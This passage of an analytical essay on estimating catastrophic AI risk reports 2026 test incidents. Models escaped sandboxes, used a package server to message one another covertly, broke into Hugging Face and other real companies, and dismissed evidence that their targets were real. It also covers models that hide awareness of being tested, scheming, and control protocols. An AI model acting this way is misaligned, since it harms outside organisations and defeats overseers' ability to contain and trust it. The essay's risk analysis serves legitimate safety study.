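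The case at OpenAI had the most complicated causes. Models in its sandboxes sometimes needed to install software, so the company ran an internal server that fetched packages for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the server was meant to limit direct contact with the outside. But it had an internet connection, many sandboxes shared credentials for it, and its software contained undiscovered flaws. From May 2026 the models used the server to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test.

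OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the models' use of the server, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the server crashed on 4 July, security staff found that someone had taken control of it. They removed the credentials, blocked the known flaws and let testing resume on 7 July, but the models were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response had not known about the message board or understood its significance.

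The other cases trace back to Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Its test machines had open internet access when they should have had none. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured. At Anthropic, the prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, and four Claude models then attacked real targets. One attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside organisations after failing to abort its task.

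Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies and that, according to Google, Gemini stopped each time it identified them as real. OpenAI also had incidents linked to Irregular, which seem to be separate from the one at Hugging Face.

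| Case | Break-in | Developer learned of it | How it learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Own security alert, then contact with Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Anthropic, three cases | April onwards | 24 July | Search of 141,006 test runs | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Gathering transcripts for an outside review | About seven months |
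| Meta | May | Late July | Notice from Irregular | Two to three months |
| Google | May | Late July | Notice from Irregular | Two to three months |

The May date for Meta comes from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which gives it for the Irregular cases as a group, although Anthropic's began earlier.

The discoveries depended heavily on one another. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, not yet suspecting its own models. Anthropic began searching its records only because OpenAI had gone public on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Irregular warned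 the other developers in the same week or so, presumably as a result. Without OpenAI's announcement, most of these cases might still be unknown. There may be others, since Irregular declined to tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether more of its clients were affected. Irregular describes its cases as the same issue, so they are not independent failures.

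Break-ins were rare among the tests. Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

Both schools can find support in these events. OpenAI attributes its case to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible test questions, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other models away from their tasks. That sounds like interactive complexity. The package server resembles the relief valve at Three Mile Island, since a device meant to limit contact with the internet became the way out. The models also moved quickly once inside Hugging Face, going from control of one small part of the system to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

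But AI tests, unlike reactors, are loosely coupled. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, whereas a developer can stop a test at any moment and lose only some time and data. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On an aircraft carrier, one worried sailor would have been enough to halt operations.

### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the *normalisation of deviance* to explain why the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers at NASA had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, the erosion gradually came to seem acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers worried about the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove it was safe, and this could happen without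 anyone being reckless or dishonest.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way, through four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure* turns safety work into a source of delay.
- *False assurance from prior success* treats the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps information from the people who could act on it, simply because large organisations divide up their work.
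- *Erosion of independent oversight* leaves companies judging themselves.

They cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found these dynamics in every industry. They also think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA was, because the companies are young and have no mature safety standards they could use to notice that they are drifting.

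The events of the summer at OpenAI fit parts of this account well. One team saw the messages in May, but the leaders of the response in July did not know what the messages meant, which is a near-textbook case of structural secrecy. Letting the test continue after the June alert looks like accepting an anomaly, though it may have been an ordinary misjudgement by whoever was on call. The account fits less well on independent oversight. OpenAI had two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour, and Anthropic gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff. However, both companies brought in outsiders after the damage was done, and neither was obliged to.

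If Barkett and colleagues are right, the risk per run gradually rises with every model that causes no disaster, because the company relaxes, and an estimate based on the early runs would be too low. Learning from accidents reduces the risk. The three historical cases in their paper cannot show which effect is stronger, because they were chosen for the quality of their investigations, all of which followed disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

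### Whether known good practice would have been enough

Since the risk floor assumes perfect skill, only accidents that established practice would not have prevented are evidence for one.

By this test, the Irregular cases give little support to the idea of a floor. Anyone who relies on a machine being cut off from the internet should check that it is. In its September assessment of its four cases, Anthropic says they would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It had earlier listed other measures that could have helped, such as watching the logs while the tests ran. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues more generally that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the summer's failures.

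Thallam's verdict is less complete for the models themselves. In July Anthropic regarded its cases as mainly operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that their targets were real and continuing recklessly. Its tests before release had not revealed anything so severe, and it could not find a single root cause in training. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Some safeguards also failed together with the model. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the worst case, because it too accepted the reasoning that everything was simulated. Isolation would have prevented the models from doing harm, but no established practice would have made them behave well. The improvement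 between models suggests that developers can still reduce such behaviour through training.

The Hugging Face case is harder to judge. The flaws in the package server were unknown, so nobody could have repaired them. But OpenAI's use of shared credentials broke one of the oldest rules in computer security, which is to give each system only the access it needs. Stopping the test in June would probably also have prevented the break-in. The instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in commercial use might have prevented it too, since a later OpenAI experiment found that they cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

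A follower of Perrow would object that every accident looks preventable in hindsight, since someone can always find a rule that would have helped. The objection has some force here, because few people before 2026 would have thought to look for test models leaving messages for one another in a package server. But the developers did not need to foresee the messages. Separate credentials and a habit of stopping when something looks odd would have protected them against many dangers they had not imagined, and the high-reliability school mainly recommends precautions of this kind.

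The incident that best supports a floor on risk is one that misconfiguration cannot explain. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Testers have good reason to do this, since a model may behave differently in an artificial setting than in the real world. If informative tests must be realistic, and realistic tests expose real systems to the model, then testing how dangerous a model is carries some risk. Closer supervision can reduce that risk, but nobody has shown by how much.

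## How low a risk can be shown to be

A developer might reduce a model's risk almost to zero and still be unable to show this. The actual risk depends on the model, its safeguards and how people use it. The risk that anyone can demonstrate also depends on how much evidence they have, so it may be thousands of times higher. Suppose a model that could never cause a catastrophe passes 1,000 safety tests. The tests alone show only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A model that fails once in 5,000 uses could easily pass them all too.

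Nobody can observe the actual risk, so companies and governments have to act on the evidence. A regulator who demanded proof that the risk was below one in a million would block safe models along with dangerous ones, but accepting weaker evidence would sometimes let a dangerous model through.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

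(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is called the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

If a total risk of 0.25% were spread evenly over 200 runs, each run could carry a risk of one in 80,000. Showing a failure rate that low takes 3 × 80,000 = 240,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 380,000, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. If Anthropic's search of its 141,006 hacking tests had found no break-ins, the upper bound on the break-in rate would have been about one in 47,000.

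Testing is much less practical if each trial has to be a whole run. At the 2026 pace of 42 flagship releases in 265 days, 240,000 runs would take more than 4,000 years. Testers can get more trials by counting each query to a single model as a trial, but then the failure rate per trial has to be far lower. In the earlier example of a model that answers 20 billion queries a day, the risk per query had to be about one in a hundred trillion. Showing that would take 300 trillion test queries, as many as the model would answer in 41 years.

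The rule also assumes that the trials represent real use and that testers recognise failures. Both conditions are hard to meet for catastrophes. Testers cannot let a real catastrophe happen, so they count something milder, such as a break-in or a usable recipe for a weapon, and then have to judge how often it would lead to disaster.

### Ultra-high reliability in software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. The best-known requirement, described in Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), was that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The limit is so strict because airliners fly so many hours in total. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

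Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and a tester with no prior opinion about that rate. The tester should then believe that the program will run for another *t* hours without failing with probability *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

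A tester who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. A tester who wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it is that reliable before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found each kind too weak.

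A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence that its next model will be safe. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a company that had built 20 safe models would still have a 1 in 22 chance (about 4.5%) of failing on the next one. The formula also assumes that the next product is like the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. The assumption is especially doubtful for frontier models, because they differ so much from one another.

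Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause failures rarely and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Combining a good track record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

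NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy continuously would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

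Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests through redundancy. Three teams would write separate programs for the same job, and the aircraft would follow the majority. If each program failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the engineers would have to show that the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

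Neither paper claims that highly reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They argue that even if engineers achieved ultra-high reliability, they would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is a little more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

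AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought in 1993 that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. They also found that testing becomes practical when inputs are rare and quick to check. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days instead of a million years. Some uses of AI may involve few important decisions, each of which testers can simulate quickly. The main difficulty would then be making the simulations realistic.

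The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough, and instead describes good practice. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety system as well. AI developers can similarly isolate a model, monitor it and limit what it can reach, so that safety doesn't depend on the model alone. To claim that the combination is extremely safe, they still have to show that the layers don't fail together.

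### The chance that the argument is wrong

If testing can't show that a risk is low enough, a developer has to argue for it. A structured, auditable argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use is a *safety case*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

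P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The last term of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

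The lowest risk we can believe is the chance that the calculation is flawed *multiplied by* the chance of catastrophe if it is. In the example, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, but the risk is a thousand times smaller because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. People therefore overstate the limit when they say we can't believe a calculated risk is lower than the chance that the calculation is wrong.

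The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, contained a flaw of this kind. It relied on an analysis that put the risk of the machine destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. One reason for confidence was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. The experts who approved the collider missed a problem that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after it had run for five years. The Earth's survival was poor evidence, since nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. The flaw turned out to be harmless, because their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

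Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument is generally as likely to overestimate a risk as to underestimate it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid everything, even though nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. That reply doesn't apply to advanced AI, because people have described several plausible ways it could cause a catastrophe.

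Developers can reduce the risk from a flaw in one safety argument by making a second that doesn't depend on it. A 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create dangerous black holes gave three arguments. The first was that such black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't evaporate, they would keep their electric charge, so the ones that cosmic rays create would have been dangerous too, and Earth has survived those. The third was that if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

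Safety cases for AI don't rest on a theory as well tested as physics, so the chance that one contains a flaw is presumably much higher than one in a thousand. If it were 1%, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in 800 to keep the overall risk below one in 80,000. Nobody knows how to estimate that probability with any precision.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

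An ordinary safety test records only whether the model misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the probability *p* that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, for example by asking the same question many times and counting the bad answers. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses often has a small chance of producing that behaviour.

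Jones and colleagues then convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and look at the queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that if we plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ against ψ, the points for these queries should lie close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

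In one set of experiments, the researchers tested several Claude models on up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all the settings, the new method's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

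Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer gave the model more power, kept it running or moved its weights elsewhere. They tried to predict the highest probability, across up to 90,000 sets of instructions, that the model would choose the bad answer. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the harder cases where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than the other. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written answers may not predict what it would do when acting freely.

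Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. They expect the line to continue further, but a popular model might answer a trillion queries in 50 days. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a trillion would extend the line by nine orders of magnitude, three times as far on the logarithmic scale as anything they checked. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that can fail when attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. A hidden backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase might not show up in the ten highest scores.

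The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. It proposes calculating how a whole range of inputs would pass through the network. In one version, the researchers start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of inputs. They calculate the average and spread of the first layer's outputs, approximate the result with another Gaussian, and repeat this for each layer. The last layers belong to the catastrophe detector, so the final distribution estimates how often the detector would go off.

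A toy example shows why this could detect events that no test would find. Suppose the detector goes off only if an action is extreme in 20 ways at once, and the researchers find the feature inside the model that causes each one. If each feature is active 1% of the time, they could estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.01^20, or 10^−40. Multiplying assumes that the features are independent, an assumption that failed for the separately written programs. If one underlying cause activated all 20, the chance could be as high as 1%.

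When the Center described this work, its methods had not yet outperformed *importance sampling*, an established technique that tests suspicious inputs more often than they would occur and then corrects for the difference. The Center also didn't know how to build a good enough detector. A method that approximates a model's typical behaviour well may still miss features that matter only in rare catastrophes. The proposal may be most useful for catching a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The Center expects such a model to slip up occasionally, so its estimated risk would be much higher than an honest model's. Researchers could tell the two apart even if both estimates were inaccurate.

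### Models that suspect a test

The rule of three and the forecasts of rare behaviour rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. If the model can tell tests from real use, a clean record may show only that it behaves well when tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign in an evaluation and act differently after release.

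Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it does so in 96% of trials. Only 9,600 of 240,000 clean trials would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would rise from one in 80,000 to one in 3,200. If the model suspected every test, no number of trials could bound that rate.

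The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can mention that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. If it is equally suspicious in real use, its tests may still be representative. The important factor is how much its behaviour changes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing models' awareness of being tested increased their covert harmful behaviour, and strengthening it reduced that behaviour. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one test saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one artificial environment, and peralice calls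 the findings very tentative.

The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a difference in the other direction. During long tasks, all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured.

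If the OpenAI result holds more widely, safety tests may sometimes overstate the danger. They would still be a poor basis for a claim of one in 80,000, because nobody could convert the failure rate in tests into a failure rate in use without measuring the gap between them. Hsu and Arnesen have started to track that gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for saying little about it in its report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but does little to estimate whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

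Testers can't rely on models to disclose when they recognize a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Researchers can look for undisclosed awareness inside the network, but Apollo Research notes that outside testers often lack the access this requires.

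### Ruling out scheming

Test awareness matters most if a model might be *scheming*, which means pretending to share its developer's aims so it can act against them later. Such a model has a strong reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much favourable evidence could reduce the probability of scheming in an AI that outperforms the best human experts.

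The evidence would come from the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on other models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all of it would look quite favourable, and even then the probability of scheming might still be around 3%. Greenblatt stresses that a model can be safe without anyone being able to show it, so an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming doesn't mean the developer could become very confident of that in 80% of cases.

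Greenblatt compares the 3% with a limit of 0.25% on the existential risk from a company over its whole lifetime, though ideally the limit would cover the entire industry. To get from 3% to 0.25%, a developer would need further evidence that was about 12 times as likely if the model was safe as if it wasn't. The developer could look for more evidence that the model isn't scheming, or show that its safeguards would stop the model even if it was. Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that no affordable set of safeguards could justify even a tenfold reduction in the risk estimate.

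The 3% is a personal judgement, and Greenblatt expects such estimates to depend heavily on what people believed before they saw the evidence. Someone who thought the same favourable results left only a 0.5% chance of scheming would need further evidence of just 2 to 1 against scheming.

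## How risk accumulates over repeated runs

Once a developer has estimated the risk from one model, by testing or judgement, the total risk depends on how many models follow and whether they carry the same risk. The 63% in the opening example came from a constant 1% risk over 100 runs. In practice, the risk would probably rise as models became more capable and fall as developers learned to make them safer, and these changes can affect the total more than the starting figure does.

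### The formula for a constant risk

If a run causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, it passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Risk per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

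When the total risk is small, it is close to *np*, the risk per run multiplied by the number of runs. Expanding (1 − *p*)^*n* gives 1 − *np* + *n*(*n* − 1)*p*²/2 − …, so *np* is too high by roughly half of (*np*)². At an *np* of 10%, the error is about half a percentage point. At an *np* of 100%, the true total is about 63%, so *np* is too inaccurate to use. But *np* never understates the total, even if the runs are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

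The total risk depends almost entirely on *np*, the number of runs multiplied by the risk per run, so 1,000 runs at 0.1% carry the same 63% risk as 100 runs at 1%. A developer that made each model ten times safer but built ten times as many would face about the same total risk as before.

### Risks that change from run to run

Let *h*_*k* be the hazard at run *k*, meaning the probability that run *k* causes a catastrophe given that all the earlier runs passed safely. The chance of getting through *n* runs is then

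*S*_*n* = (1 − *h*_1)(1 − *h*_2) … (1 − *h*_*n*)

Each run reduces the remaining chance of survival by a fraction *h*_*k*, the hazard of that run, so the chance of surviving every run is the product of the factors (1 − *h*_*k*). Statisticians use the same product for deaths and mechanical failures, as in *The Statistical Compass* (2026). It holds whether or not the runs are independent, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier runs having been safe.

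For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that every run carries a 2% risk and a 50% chance that no run carries any. The hazard at the first run is 1%. Each safe run makes the harmless case more likely, so the hazard falls to about 0.23% by run 101, even though the runs themselves have not become safer. The total risk over the first 100 runs is 43%, compared with 63% for a constant 1% hazard. That 43% is the average of 87% in the dangerous case and zero in the harmless one. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an online essay, warns that a survival curve can mislead when events are strongly correlated, because it shows only this kind of average.

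We can add hazards instead of multiplying survival probabilities. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of research on the human lifespan, defines the *cumulative hazard* as the sum of −ln(1 − *h*_*k*) over all the steps so far. When the hazards are small, this is close to their sum. The chance of survival is *e* raised to minus the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard over a programme of runs is 0.05, the total risk is about 4.9%, however the hazards are spread among the runs.

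### Certainty in the limit

If every hazard stays above some fixed positive level ε, however low, the chance of surviving *n* runs is at most (1 − ε)^*n*. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so catastrophe is certain in the limit. But if the hazards fall fast enough for their sum to be finite, and none of them is 100%, there is a positive chance of never having a catastrophe.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) illustrates both halves of this result with computer backups. Suppose each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail, so the data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a tiny constant chance that something destroys every drive at once, such as a giant comet, the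 chance of lasting forever drops to zero, no matter how many drives the owner buys.

If the risk per run never drops below some fixed level above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. It is also certain if the risk falls toward zero too slowly. The following two cases both start at a risk of 1% per run.

In the first case, the hazard at run *k* is 1%/*k*², so it is 0.25% at the second run and 0.01% at the tenth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.64. As Eubanks shows for a nearly identical sequence, infinitely many runs are together about as dangerous as 1.64 runs at the starting risk. The total risk over all runs is about 1.6%.

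In the second case, the hazard of run *k* is 1%/*k*, so the second run has a 0.5% risk and the tenth 0.1%. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of *k*. After a million runs it is only 14.4, which makes the total risk about 13%.

| Hazard at run *k* | After 10 runs | After 100 runs | After a million runs | For ever |
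|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Practically certain | Certain |
| 1%/*k* | 2.9% | 5.1% | 13% | Certain |
| 1%/*k*² | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | Practically certain | Certain |

At the 2026 pace of about 58 flagship releases a year, a million runs would take more than 17,000 years. The total risk in the second case would not reach 50% until about 7 × 10^29 runs, when the universe would be roughly a billion billion times its present age. The total does approach 100% as the number of runs grows, but a government can learn almost nothing about the next century from that.

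As the last row of the table shows, a constant hazard of 0.01% per run eventually leads to certain catastrophe, while a hazard falling as 1%/*k*² gives a 98.4% chance of surviving forever. Yet over 100 runs the constant hazard is safer. If something will end the exposure after a few hundred runs, such as a ban or a safe system that makes later failures harmless, the size of the early hazards matters much more than whether the infinite sum converges.

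### What lowers the hazard and what raises it

The hazard falls when developers find better safety methods or learn from their mistakes, and it rises when they build more capable models. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a simple example that combines both effects. The danger from technology grows over time as (1 + *t*)^*k*, while safety measures, which improve independently, multiply it by (1 + *t*)^−2. If *k* is below 1, safety outpaces the danger by enough that the hazards have a finite sum, and civilisation may survive for ever. If *k* is above 1, catastrophe is certain, even though safety improves at the same rate.

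The two cases worked out above are related in the same way. If safety methods alone would make the hazard fall as 1%/*k*², but the danger from rising capability grows in proportion to *k*, the hazard falls only as 1%/*k*. This raises the total risk over an unlimited future from 1.6% to certainty. Competition may also raise the hazard. Großmann suggests that it may favour AI systems whose behaviour helps them perform or persist, even if they are less aligned.

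Repeated risk reductions can also shrink too quickly to prevent an eventual disaster. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) considered a yearly risk of war that people keep reducing. If people cut the risk by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If each proportional cut is instead a constant fraction of the one before, the yearly risk levels off above zero and war eventually becomes certain. For example, cuts of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on would leave the yearly risk at about 81% of its starting level.

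Ordinary software may improve too slowly for the sum of the risks across runs to be finite. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, increasing testing nearly twelvefold cut the failure rate by a factor of less than four. If the hazard from AI fell at about that pace over successive runs, the hazard on run *k* would be roughly proportional to 1/*k*^0.56, and the probability of catastrophe would approach 1 as runs continued. Starting from 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 runs would be about 14%, compared with 63% if the risk stayed at 1% per run. The comparison with AI is loose, since testing one program for longer is different from building a series of new ones.

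Cumulative risk also depends on whether safety improves with each run or with each year. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, every technological experiment carries its own risk regardless of how many others are under way. Running the experiments faster or slower therefore changes when the danger arrives but not the total risk, which falls only if some experiments are cancelled.

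But safety research may make models safer over time, however many models companies build. Suppose there are 58 releases a year, each counted as a run, and the risk starts at 1% per run. If research halves the risk per run once a year, the total risk over all future runs is about 69%. At six runs a year, it is about 11%, because most of the runs happen after the risk has fallen. If the lessons of each run instead halved the risk of the next, the total would be only about 2%, regardless of how many runs happened each year.

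Real progress in safety presumably depends on researchers having both models to analyse and time to analyse them. Anthropic's newer models did better than Claude Mythos 5 in the company's simulated break-ins, but those tests measured only one kind of misbehaviour. Nobody has measured whether the risk of catastrophe falls from one model to the next.

### Learning from failed attempts

Developers can also react while a model is in use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider a company that runs millions of copies of its AI systems, which they divide into small *subsystems*, such as one copy of a model together with a second model that checks its outputs. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe by itself, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. They reject this calculation as naive, mainly because a developer that sees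 one system try and fail to cause a catastrophe will not leave the others running as before.

Their simplest example is a company that shuts down all its AI systems as soon as it catches one making a clear and competent attempt, and keeps them off until someone has approved a new safety case. Catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches any. If each attempt is independent and the attempts could continue indefinitely, the probability of this is

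P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

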